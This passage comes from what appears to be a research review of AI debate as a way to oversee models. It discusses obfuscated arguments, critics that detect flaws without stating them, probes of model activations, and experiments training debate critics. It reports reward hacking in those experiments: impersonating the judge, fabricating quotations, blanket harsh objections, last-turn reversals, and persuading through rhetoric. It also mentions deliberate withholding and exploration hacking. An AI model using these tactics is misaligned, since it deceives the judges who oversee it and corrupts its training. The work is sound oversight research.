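Stability has remained central in later theory. It is equivalent to fractional block sensitivity, which complexity theorists already used to measure how easily a function's output changes when its inputs change. Li and colleagues build their 2026 protocol around the same quantity.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) propose a method without a critic in *How to Avoid Debate*. They object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful. (The assumption of equal ability doesn't quite fit doubly-efficient debate, which allows the dishonest side unlimited computing power.) In their method, a single model proves to a much weaker verifier that it carried out a computation correctly, and the verifier asks for human judgement on only a few steps.

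Their protocols for general human judgement require the computation to be robust, meaning the result stays the same even if a fraction ε of the human answers are wrong. The protocol that needs the fewest human judgements uses a number proportional to 1/ε, but its guarantee covers only dishonest models with limited computing power. With a single model, some restriction on the computation is unavoidable. As Chen and colleagues explain, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no method of this kind works for every computation. If the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer.

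Chen and colleagues think robustness is natural to assume because human judgement is unreliable anyway, and they suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer. That helps with random mistakes, but it wouldn't protect the 1,000-step argument against a dishonest model. If the verifier's procedure has five people judge each step, the model needs to misreport only three of the 5,000 answers to get the false step accepted.

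A condition on fragility appears in the original experiments, in the second version of doubly-efficient debate, in prover-estimator debate and in a method without debate. This suggests that the difficulty comes largely from the arguments themselves, and that better debate rules will only partly solve it. The simplest version of doubly-efficient debate is an exception. It can handle an argument that depends on every step, but only because the critic checks every step.

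### From the theorem to a trained critic

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate describes an equilibrium in which the proposer commits to a strategy and the critic then responds as well as it can. Suppose the problems are stable and the proposer knows how to answer the subclaims. Then, when play is close enough to that equilibrium, the proposer answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, where ε measures how closely the conditions hold. This is an average over questions, so the judge can still be wrong about any particular one.

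The theorem also shows that a good critic exists without showing how to find it. The proof constructs the critic by gradient descent, adjusting its estimates until the proposer can't tell them from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could run this procedure, because each adjustment requires knowing the correct answers.

The critic may also need to be very large, because the upper bound on its size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. With q = 10, as in the example above, that factor is more than a billion. Dividing each claim into two subclaims reduces the factor to 64, but the 1,000-step argument then takes ten rounds instead of three. A trained model might do well at a much smaller size than the bound.

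In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried using the protocol to train small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, as proposer and critic on questions about long passages of text. Larger commercial models judged the final subclaims. Guan and Hou trained the critic to match those judgements and the proposer with reinforcement learning, updating the proposer once for every five updates to the critic.

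Neither model learned much. For the 1-billion-parameter pair, the critic's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend. The proposer's average reward was mostly negative, and its behavior hardly changed. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter models, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the critic gave probabilities near 50% even though it had access to the passage.

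Guan and Hou blame the failure on a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way language models learn, although they say their results don't refute the theory. The evidence for a structural problem seems weak. Models that can't break a claim into relevant parts don't meet the theorem's conditions, and Guan and Hou list small models, shallow debates and noisy judgements among the likely reasons for the failure. They also included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment doesn't test whether the protocol makes obfuscation unprofitable.

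Buhl and colleagues list the absence of obfuscated arguments as a key assumption of their safety case for debate. Irving, a co-author of both protocols, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that "we don't have a good solution to this problem." He also said that current models can keep up an adversarial exchange for only a couple of turns before their accuracy drops sharply, whereas human debaters can go on for dozens or hundreds. Obfuscated arguments may have little chance to appear in experiments with such short debates.

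## Flaws a critic detects but does not state

A critic can lose a debate when it can tell that an answer is bad but doesn't say why. It can also lose when an argument is obfuscated and it can't find the flaw. In both cases, the judge gets only the claim that something is wrong.

Evaluations sometimes fail to separate detecting a flaw from stating it. According to *RealCritic* (2025), an earlier benchmark, CriticBench, counted a critique as good whenever its verdict was correct. RealCritic instead requires the critique to lead to a better solution.

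### Three abilities on one scale

In their 2022 paper testing critiques as an aid to human readers, Saunders and colleagues also compared three abilities of the same model. As a generator, it writes an answer; as a discriminator, it judges whether an answer has a flaw; and as a critic, it describes the flaw. Because the model learned all three tasks together, the researchers expected the critic to have access to any information the generator had about a mistake.

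To put these abilities on one scale, they measured how much each one improves the generator's answers:

- G is the average quality of a single answer.
- D is the average quality when the generator writes two answers to the same question and the discriminator picks the one it considers less likely to be flawed.
- C is the average quality when the model writes a critique of each answer, a human checks both critiques, and the answer with the less serious valid flaw wins.

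This is best-of-N selection with N = 2. Both answers address the same question, so recognizing which questions are hard does not raise the discriminator's score.

For example, suppose the generator is right half the time, so G is 50%. If its two answers succeed or fail independently, both are right in a quarter of pairs and both are wrong in another quarter. The choice matters only in the other half, so even a perfect selector would reach just 75%. A discriminator that picks the right answer in 80% of these mixed pairs gets

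D = 25% + 0.8 × 50% = 65%.

Now suppose the critic names a real flaw in 40% of wrong answers. The human throws out every objection to a right answer, so the critic settles 40% of the mixed pairs correctly and a coin flip settles the rest. That makes 70% of mixed pairs correct, and

C = 25% + 0.7 × 50% = 60%.

The discriminator-critique gap is D − C, which is 5 points here. A positive gap means the model is better at recognizing bad answers than at describing what is wrong with them.

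### What the 2022 measurements found

Saunders and colleagues found a positive gap for summaries and for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver makes each variable true or false so that every clause in a list holds. The gap was negative for adding six-digit numbers and for RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about short texts. It may have shrunk on most of the artificial tasks as models became more capable, but it moved the other way on RACE. For summaries, the most realistic task, the gap stayed about the same across all five models. Larger models got better both at writing critiques and at telling good summaries from bad ones.

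The gap can be negative because C includes help from whoever checks the critiques, so the critic can guess at a flaw without knowing whether the answer has one. Suppose the discriminator in the example had no idea which sums were wrong, so that D was 50%. The critic could still object to every sum by naming the digit where mistakes are most common. If this guess were right for 40% of wrong sums, C would be 60% and the gap would be −10 points. The researchers expected the advantage from guessing to be small for larger models, because finding a flaw is much harder than checking one.

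In debate, the guesses go to a judge who may accept a false one, so C probably overstates how useful the critic would be. Saunders and colleagues also tried a version with no human check, in which their largest model compared an honest summary with a deliberately misleading one. For each summary, the model wrote several critiques, kept the one it rated most helpful, and used that rating to measure how bad the summary was. Accuracy rose with the number of critiques but leveled off below the accuracy of the model's direct yes-or-no judgement.

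They took this as a sign that a simple two-step debate would work less well on this task than training directly on human labels. But the helpfulness rating didn't measure severity, so the model may have chosen valid but trivial complaints. When humans did the checking, they did better with eight critiques than with one, but still seemed to do worse than the discriminator.

Even if the discriminator is better, a developer who trains on its verdicts and skips the critiques risks reinforcing labelers' mistakes, because the discriminator learns from human labels. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. Labelers would mark code containing it as safe, and the discriminator would learn to do the same. A critic could still point it out, because people can verify a vulnerability they would never have found themselves.

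### Innocent reasons for the gap

A model can have good reason to doubt an answer without knowing of any particular flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that their discriminator might have recognized a labeler's writing style and learned that this labeler's summaries tended to be worse. Statistical cues like this can make a model's doubts right most of the time without giving a judge a specific flaw to check.

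Other knowledge is about the answer itself but is hard to put into words. People can tell a cat from a dog at a glance, yet struggle to explain why a photo of a cat doesn't show a dog. Someone who smiles well in photographs may be unable to say why another person's smile looks false. Unlike a guess based on writing style, this knowledge would help the judge if the critic could express it. The researchers acknowledge that their approach has no solution for problems a model can't put into words.

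The gap alone can't show whether the cause is one of these cases or deliberate withholding, because D and C measure only how often each method picks the better answer. A critic that leaves out a flaw it could name gets the same score as one that can't put the flaw into words. Withholding is an unlikely explanation for the 2022 results, because those models learned by imitating human-written critiques and nothing in their training rewarded leaving flaws out. That reasoning doesn't apply to models trained in other ways.

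### Errors that show up in a model's activations

More recently, researchers have looked for unstated knowledge inside the model. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing text. If the probe can distinguish correct text from incorrect text, the activations contain information about the error, even if the model doesn't mention it.

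*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) used one probe to read the answer a model was about to give and another to read the correct answer. The researchers predicted a mistake when the two disagreed. Such detectors were 80–90% accurate in the model's later layers, so the correct answer was often recoverable even when the model wrote a different one.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, studied errors in text that the model reads, which is closer to the critic's situation. They put wrong intermediate results into multi-step arithmetic problems and had small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, continue the work. Given one corrupted problem and one clean one, a probe identified the corrupted one more than 98% of the time, and more than 91% of the time for kinds of error missing from the probe's training data. Yet the models that answered without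 extended reasoning expressed no doubt in any of the 258 problems each received.

However, nobody had asked the models to look for a mistake. Some prompts asked for a confidence score, but the scores were uninformative. The probe also couldn't predict whether the final answer would be wrong. When the researchers had the model redo the corrupted step, the probe flagged errors far less often, but the answers were no more accurate. The activations may contain information that the model cannot use, let alone explain.

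Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, came closer to getting models to state the errors they detect internally. They inserted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four models. On grade-school problems, the three models based on DeepSeek-R1 left the error uncorrected but still reached the right final answer in 55–78% of cases, and they openly corrected it in less than 6%. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, often corrected the error openly.

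The researchers then computed the average difference in activations between these silent recoveries and ordinary correct runs. They added this difference to the models' activations while the models searched other solutions for the first wrong step. On one benchmark, every model found about 5% more of the errors. In a few cases, the models also flagged more correct solutions as wrong, so part of the gain may come from flagging errors more readily. Overall scores still rose, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

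But silent recovery nearly disappeared when the mistakes were the models' own. In unaltered runs, wrong reasoning followed by a right answer made up at most 1.9% of cases. This makes sense because an inserted 3 + 4 = 6 contradicts something the model knows well, whereas its own mistakes are more likely to reflect what it doesn't know. When the same model plays proposer and critic, the critic mostly faces the model's own mistakes. The arithmetic probes did detect models' own errors, so models may have some unstated knowledge of these mistakes too, but arithmetic is a very simple case.

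### A critic that could classify but was slow to persuade

Kenton and colleagues ran two experiments that separate detection from persuasion in a newer model. In their main debate runs, the critic's reward stopped rising fairly early. To find out whether the critic could do better, they froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time basing its reward on the correct answers.

In one experiment, the critic earned its reward by correctly saying whether a solution was right or wrong. It learned to do this reasonably well, including on problems outside its training data. In the other, it earned its reward when the frozen judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. Its reward rose only slowly in this second experiment. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy or too hard to change, but they did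 not analyze the critiques in detail and left the cause to future work.

This looks like the 2022 gap, though the two experiments are not directly comparable. The critic's reward for classifying depends only on its own verdict, while its reward for persuading also depends on how the judge responds. In mathematics, the critic may also have no specific flaw to withhold. It can solve the problem itself, notice that its final answer differs, and correctly call the solution wrong without finding the faulty step. It would then have little to tell the judge beyond its own answer. Even a critic that has found the step may not have room to explain it, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their word limits can have this effect when errors are subtle.

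A noisy judge would slow learning even if the critiques were good. Suppose a good critique raises the chance that each of the judge's votes is correct from 50% to 60%, while a useless one leaves it unchanged. With eight votes, as in the main runs, the useless critique would score at least as well as the good one about 44% of the time. Training could still work, but it would take many comparisons. If critiques never changed the judge's votes, the two critiques would score the same on average and the critic would have nothing to learn from.

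It seems unlikely that the judge was impossible to persuade, since critics in other runs by the same team won it over with invalid objections. The gpt-oss judge in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues seldom checked the work for itself after a critic had spoken, and was if anything too easily persuaded. A judge might still resist accurate objections in particular, if they are harder to follow than confident false ones.

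A judge model's activations can also contain information that its verdicts don't reflect. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judge models on pairs of answers in which the better-looking answer was the worse one. The judges' verdicts agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, while probes on their activations agreed 84.6% of the time. Much of that difference came from superficial features, since answer length alone predicted the human label about 80% of the time. With the influence of length and other surface features removed, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

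*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) may explain how a critic can detect a flaw without stating it. LLM judges appear to form an evaluation in their middle and later layers, and their reliability also depends on how that evaluation reaches the output.

The evidence is less consistent for judges that assess one answer at a time, as the judge does in debate training. Mukherjee and Sitaram found no advantage for probes on two such benchmarks, but each benchmark had only 80 human scores. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), Haldar, Cho and colleagues had 1,280 summaries to train probes on. The probes agreed with experts better than the judges' own scores did in seven of eight comparisons, though two of the seven margins were small enough to be noise.

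The difference between the judges' scores and the probes was largest for fluency. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the two judges' scores were at −0.42 and −0.11, and the probes were at 0.56 and 0.60. The scoring instructions may partly explain the judges' poor agreement, because they penalized formatting problems and every summary was in lowercase. Neither study used debates, but if the same thing happens in them, a judge could detect a valid objection internally without changing its verdict, and the critic would earn no reward for raising it.

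To help locate the obstacle, researchers could collect wrong solutions that the critic correctly classifies as wrong. They would then show the frozen judge two critiques of each, one by the trained critic and one of the same length by an expert who knows where the flaw is. If only the expert's critiques change the verdict, the problem is what the critic writes. If neither critique changes it, the obstacle is either the judge or a word limit too tight for anyone. The expert should also check whether the critic named the real flaw, since a critique can be accurate and still fail to persuade.

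Researchers could test for noise by repeating the training with more votes per critique. With 64 votes instead of eight, the useless critique in the earlier example would match or beat the good one only about 15% of the time. The critic should learn much faster if the judge is merely noisy, but hardly any faster if critiques rarely change the judge's verdict.

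## What critics learn when they are rewarded for winning

Debate training reinforces any objection that wins the verdict, whether or not the flaw is real. When the answer is sound, the critic gets almost no reward for conceding and more for any objection that sometimes wins. It therefore has an incentive to object to every answer.

Real flaws may still persuade the judge more often, but the critic has to find them first. Suppose it finds the flaw in 30% of wrong answers, and a real flaw wins the verdict 80% of the time. A critic that objects only to real flaws then wins on 24% of wrong answers. A stock complaint, such as that the solution skips essential steps, requires no search. If it wins 40% of the time, it wins more often than that on wrong answers and also works on right ones. A critic that searched first and fell back on the stock complaint would do best, winning on 52% of wrong answers.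 But training will preserve the search only if the extra wins it brings are distinguishable from noise in the judge's verdicts.

### How much an objection tells the judge

Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are flawed. One critic objects to 95% of the flawed answers and 90% of the sound ones, which makes 285 + 630 = 915 objections. Only 285 of them concern flawed answers, so an objection raises the judge's estimate of the chance that an answer is flawed from 30% to 31%. Another critic objects to 70% of the flawed answers and 10% of the sound ones, which makes 210 + 70 = 280 objections. An objection from this critic raises the estimate to 75%.

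In general, if a share f of answers is flawed, and the critic objects to a share a of the flawed answers and a share b of the sound ones, then

P(flawed, given an objection) = fa / (fa + (1 − f)b).

A test that counted only objections to flawed answers would rank the critic with 915 objections higher. The reward would also favor that critic if the judge rejected every answer that drew an objection. A judge that accounted for how often this critic objects would ignore its objections, but developers usually keep the judge fixed during debate training. The judge may therefore keep giving objections the weight that the selective critic's deserved, long after training has produced the indiscriminate one.

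This calculation assumes the judge learns only that the critic objected. If the critic names an input that breaks a program, the judge can run the program on that input and doesn't need to know how often the critic objects. The problem is worst for objections that the judge can't check.

### Harsh critiques and late reversals

Elasky and colleagues, whose untrained critic could agree with the proposer, found that judges rejected correct answers about as often with debate as without it. Training can change how often this happens. Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent 2026 experiment in which two copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, debated the harder problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. The main judge was a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. In the shorter protocol, the critic spoke once. In the longer one, the proposer replied and the critic then spoke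 a final time. Each training step used 64 problems, with eight debates on each.

The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose throughout training. With the weak judge, both protocols did better than training against the judge alone and worse than training on the correct answers, as the researchers had expected. But in the longer protocol, the judge became much less accurate after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

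The transcripts show why. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly, repeatedly calling it an incomplete or inadequate proof. In the longer protocol, it also learned to agree with the proposer in its first turn and denounce the solution in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply.

The researchers also tried the Qwen model itself as the judge. It was a better judge, classifying solutions almost perfectly at the start. It still came to reject more correct ones, but more gradually.

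The gain in accuracy is weak evidence for debate. The results come from a single random seed, and the researchers had worked more on the prompts for debate than on those for the comparison without a critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model had nearly mastered these problems before training, and they think this is why the researchers capped its reasoning at 768 tokens. The finding about the critic's behavior is easier to believe, because the behavior is visible in the transcripts and is what one would expect from the reward.

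### Word limits

Kenton and colleagues had a similar result in their first attempts, which set no limit on length. The critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favored verbose arguments. In response, the team imposed its limits of 50 to 150 words.

These limits stabilized training. With them, debate's peak accuracy of 74.7% recovered about 45% of the gap between training without a critic (72.6%) and training on the correct answers (77.3%):

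(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

A gain of two points is small. The team calculated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The calculation also pools four debate runs that had different word limits or prompts, and compares them with three runs that had no critic. Only one run had the correct answers.

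Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy with debate stayed near its peak. That seems right, since a developer without correct answers to check against can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert text made to look like it came from the judge or the absent critic. About 90% of solutions contained such text by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

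*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports an even larger failure from self-play without a critic. On grade-school mathematics problems, the share of a small model's answers that the judge passed rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the model's accuracy stayed at about 20%. Its mistakes had become more convincing. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of wrong answers that a frozen judge accepted rose from 44% to 93%.

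With a critic, the proposer in the Kenton experiments did not develop the impersonation trick, though it still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic conceded often at the start of training but rarely by the end. Some critics were prompted to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, and others to make the strongest case against the solution, but after training they all behaved the same way.

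The critic had settled on two main strategies. One was to point out steps that the proposer had skipped or not justified, which the judge found convincing. The other was to quibble over the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. Such quibbles won some of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority. Even the more successful strategy doesn't necessarily expose wrong answers, because a solution can skip a step and still reach the correct answer, and the judge was supposed to rule only on the final answer.

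Word limits are a cruder remedy than penalizing false objections directly, because they cut careful explanations along with padding. But at 150 words, the critic was already using bold type and emphatic language and could occasionally dominate the debate. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

### A weakened judge

In another set of runs, the team switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, so that the judge was unlikely to solve the problems itself. The critic now relied mostly on bluffing, and the judge was easily swayed. The critic made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, using bold type and capitals. Its valid objections were almost all about copying mistakes.

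The judge could have checked quotations against the solution without doing any mathematics, so the weakness the critic had learned to exploit had little to do with the difficulty of the problems. A program that checks quotations would easily remove it. *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* (2026) describes such a check for legal arguments, in which a verifier checks both sides' citations and a side can't win with an invented one. A false claim that the proposer misread the question would be harder to catch automatically.

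Letting the proposer reply to the critic also improved the weakened judge's verdicts, and the proposer became nearly as accurate on new problems as it was under the normal judge without rebuttals. Rebuttals brought no advantage with the normal judge. However, they were full of capital letters and accusations against the critic. Kenton and colleagues take the better verdicts as tentative evidence for longer debates, but say that neither the critiques nor the rebuttals were what they had hoped for.

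### Selecting the most damaging critique

Arcadia Alignment studied the critic's incentives without training any models. Its researchers sampled many outputs for each role and selected among them, which is a cheaper way to see where training might lead. Let p(x, y) be the judge's probability that answer x is correct after reading critique y. With ideal play on both sides, the value of the game is

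max over answers x of [ min over critiques y of p(x, y) ].

The main experiments used 28 questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually got wrong. They were programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 answers and 50 critiques of each answer. When the debate included rebuttals, they also sampled 20 rebuttals to each critique, for a total of more than 50,000 model calls and about $500 per question.

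To vary the strength of the critic, they calculated what would happen if it drew m critiques at random from the 50 and used the most damaging one. If the critiques are ranked from 1 (least damaging) to 50 (most damaging), the one with rank r gets used with probability

(r/50)^m − ((r − 1)/50)^m.

With m = 1, the critic is equally likely to use any critique. With m = 10, it uses the most damaging critique 18% of the time and one of the ten most damaging 89% of the time. The researchers treated the proposer's 50 answers the same way, scoring each by its average result against the critic's selection.

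When the proposer chose answers by the judge's score alone, accuracy rose by about 20 points on the ARC puzzles but fell on the programming problems. Adding a critic without selecting among its critiques (m = 1) restored much of the lost accuracy on programming and also helped on the Lean proofs. Selecting the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no further difference in any of the three domains. Rebuttals raised accuracy on programming and ARC but lowered it on Lean, and selecting the best rebuttals had no measurable further effect.

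Arcadia Alignment describes its results on optimizing the critic as inconclusive. Stronger selection puts more weight on a few critiques, which makes the estimates noisier and could hide a small benefit. The effect of selection also varied between questions, which the averages don't show. On five of the ten programming problems, selection helped because the stronger critiques contained an input on which the program fails. On another, even the strongest critic couldn't find such an input, and selection made the results worse.

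One of the successes shows how little the judge may have checked. A program used a guessed formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network. In a weak critique, the critic tried several small networks and concluded that the formula matched each time by accident, which left the judge 59% confident in the program. In a stronger critique, the critic considered a center with two endpoints, where the formula gives 6, and said the right answer was 4. The judge's confidence fell to zero.

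The formula is wrong in that case, but the right answer is 5. The first step reaches an endpoint and the second returns to the center. From there, the walk makes one wrong turn on average, which adds two steps, and then takes one more step to the other endpoint. The critique's conclusion was true even though its arithmetic was wrong, and the judge, which had to answer in a single word, accepted the critique completely. If the judge can't detect such a mistake, a similar calculation might persuade it to reject a correct program.

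### Why a fixed critic was enough in one study and not in another

In the Arcadia Alignment experiments, a fixed critic that followed a prompt provided nearly all of the benefit. Kenton and colleagues, however, report that their preliminary runs with frozen critics did no better than runs with no critic, and sometimes did worse. They conclude that the critic must be trained along with the proposer. That is a strong conclusion to draw from preliminary runs reported without figures, but both findings might be correct for several reasons.

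One is that the proposers were under different kinds of pressure. Best-of-N can only choose among answers the model already gives. A proposer trained over many steps can move toward answers it would almost never have given at the start, including ones that exploit whatever a frozen critic misses. It can also learn a trick on one problem and use it on all the others. Arcadia Alignment notes that its method can't detect this, because the method selects answers separately for each question.

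The fixed critic in the Arcadia experiments also had an advantage because its score for each answer was averaged over all 50 critiques. A follow-up analysis in the comments under the post found that averaging several critiques had a large effect, while picking the most damaging one added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. Much of the apparent benefit of criticism may therefore have come from making the judge's score less noisy, and a frozen critic that writes one critique per answer would reduce that noise less.

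The critics also differed in whether they could reason privately. To save money, Arcadia Alignment turned off private reasoning, so the critic had to look for flaws in text the judge could read. It would often name several supposed flaws and withdraw them before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust it. The best of ten critiques from such a critic may not be much better than the rest. The critic in the Kenton runs could work through the problem in private and then write a short statement, so training had more to improve.

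The tasks also differ. A critic can refute a program with one failing input, while it may have to solve a whole mathematics problem to refute a numerical answer. That could make a prompted critic more useful on code. But the ARC puzzles and Lean proofs showed the same pattern, so the type of task is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

*RLAC* (2025) provides more direct evidence on frozen critics. In its programming experiments, the critic proposed a test that the program might fail, and an external validator ran the test to decide who won. Over three rounds of training, the share of proposed tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% with a frozen critic but stayed above 39% with a trained one. The frozen critic had started to repeat minor variations of the same tests. A shortage of errors to find can't fully explain the decline, because the programs trained against the improving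 critic were better (93.3% correct, compared with 92.1%).

The same comparison on short biographies was less clear. A proposer trained against a frozen critic made slightly fewer errors per fact stated, but partly because it said less. It averaged 17.8 correct facts per biography, compared with 21.6 when the critic was also trained. When the researchers replaced the validator's findings with random labels, the model was slightly less accurate after training than before it.

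This supports the claim by Kenton and colleagues that a frozen critic falls behind. But the *RLAC* critic earned a reward only when the validator confirmed the error. A critic trained with a fallible judge can learn to find the proposer's new mistakes or to exploit the judge's mistakes, and the Qwen critic often exploited the judge's. Training the critic is probably necessary in long runs, but it helps only as far as the judge can tell real flaws from invented ones.

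### Rhetoric and human judges

The judges in these experiments were language models, and people may have different weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric alone can change a human judge's verdict. They used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect.

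The researchers then rewrote the speeches of one side, either the one accusing the culprit or its opponent, in one of four ways. They made the speeches longer, added jargon, added logical fallacies, or kept returning to information from early in the debate, which exploits a bias called anchoring. This produced 64 manipulated debates. Each of 369 participants judged either one of these or one of the four originals.

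The rewriting moved verdicts toward the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Participants sided with the first speaker 67% of the time when that speaker's arguments had been manipulated, and 50% when the other speaker's had. The 8.6-point shift is about half of that difference. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself.

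Two features of the design probably make the effect larger than it would be in a real debate. Liu and colleagues screened the manipulated debates with six language models and kept only those in which at least one model's verdict moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the rebuttal responded to the original argument and couldn't point out the fallacy added later, which a live critic could have done.

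Some evidence suggests that this would help. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulated side. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Participants who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others who gave an explanation. Neither comparison is experimental, so the differences may arise because more careful readers both notice manipulation and judge better.

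Participants were also right more often when the side accusing the culprit spoke first (63%, compared with 41%). Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but there were only four stories and the same side always spoke first in each, so the two in which the culprit's accuser spoke first may have been easier.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report better results for human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group that talked with a single model arguing for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group had more room to improve because it started ten points lower, but its final accuracy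 was also about nine points higher.

AI judges benefited less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (a change that was not quite statistically significant), and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A debate that informs a person may therefore not inform the model that takes that person's place during training.

The two human studies are compatible, because debate can improve verdicts on average and still favor debaters who use rhetoric. Neither study trained its debaters to win. Liu and colleagues told their models which techniques to use, so their results don't show that a model would discover them through training. But the critics in the Kenton and Qwen experiments did learn emphatic language from an AI judge's verdicts, and an advantage of several points would be a substantial reward for a critic that happened to find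 a style that persuades people.

### Better answers from worse critiques

The Qwen proposer improved even as the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, because reinforcement learning depends on how much more reward correct solutions get than wrong ones. Suppose the judge initially accepts 90% of correct solutions and 50% of wrong ones. The critic then learns to attack everything, and the rates fall to 50% and 10%. The judge now rejects half of all correct solutions, but a correct solution is still 40 percentage points more likely to be accepted than a wrong one.

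In the Qwen experiment, the training method subtracted each problem's average reward from the reward for every attempt at it, so a penalty that fell equally on all the attempts didn't affect what the proposer learned. Arcadia Alignment similarly argues that the proposer's accuracy can improve even if the judge's doesn't, as long as the verdicts remain informative on average.

The proposer learns from differences in reward between solutions, so it can't learn when the critic wins every debate and every solution earns nothing. In the Kenton experiments, critics without word limits won nearly every debate, so the limits also preserved the differences the proposer needed.

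A gain in the accuracy of a judge's verdicts is no evidence that a proposer's answers have become more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) is an early positive result for debate training, but the improvement was in the judge's verdicts. The researchers assigned the debaters their positions, so the experiment could not show whether a proposer would learn to choose better answers.

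Poor critiques can hurt the proposer's training even if a developer intends to use only the proposer's answers, because a stock objection doesn't distinguish between answers whose flaws the judge can't see and answers that have none. Suppose that without a critic, the judge accepts a correct solution 90% of the time, a solution with an obvious mistake 40% of the time, and one with a subtle mistake 90% of the time. A stock objection that halves every rate lowers them to 45%, 20% and 45%. The proposer learns to avoid the obvious mistake, as it would have without the critic, but has no reason to avoid the subtle one. The critic would have to name the subtle mistake for the judge to accept that solution less often than the correct one.

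Accuracy can therefore rise during debate training even if the critic never exposes a convincing error. The Kenton results suggest that critics can expose such errors, since debate beat training against the judge alone. But part of this advantage may have come from discouraging crude tricks such as impersonation, and Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand which kinds of hacking debate prevents. They also don't know why accuracy levels off below what the proposer reached when trained on correct answers. Convincing errors that the critic never named and noise in the judge's verdicts could each explain some of the difference.

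Researchers can measure that difference in mathematics because they have the answers. On the tasks for which developers would need debate, they would see only the rewards, and couldn't tell from them which flaws the critic left unmentioned. If a stock objection already wins most debates, a critic also gains little by searching for a subtle flaw, so training may never produce the objection that would have exposed it.

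## Critics that never try, or deliberately withhold, the decisive objection

Reinforcement learning can make an objection more common only after the critic has tried it, even if the objection would win every debate. The rewards only rank what the model has written, whereas in imitation learning a person supplies the examples. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the same point about training in general, that exploration determines which behaviors the reward function ever evaluates.

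### Training reinforces only what it samples

Suppose that each time the critic writes a critique of a certain solution, it has a 0.001 chance of including the decisive objection. If the developer draws 16 critiques, the chance that at least one includes it is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^16 ≈ 0.016.

Only 1.6% of such groups contain the objection, so the critic needs 44 groups for an even chance of raising it at least once. If the probability were one in a million, it would need more than 43,000 groups.

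What happens in the other 98.4% of groups depends on how training turns rewards into updates. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each output against the others in its group:

A = (r − m) / s,

where r is the output's reward, m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation. Training makes outputs with a positive A more likely and outputs with a negative A less likely. Suppose 15 critiques make a stock complaint that earns 0.25, and one names the real flaw and earns 1. The average is about 0.30, so the real objection is 0.70 above it and each stock complaint is 0.05 below. That single success gives a strong push in the right direction. But if all 16 critiques earn 0.25, every difference is zero and the group gives no learning signal. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, explain that the only pressure left is then a term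 that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself.

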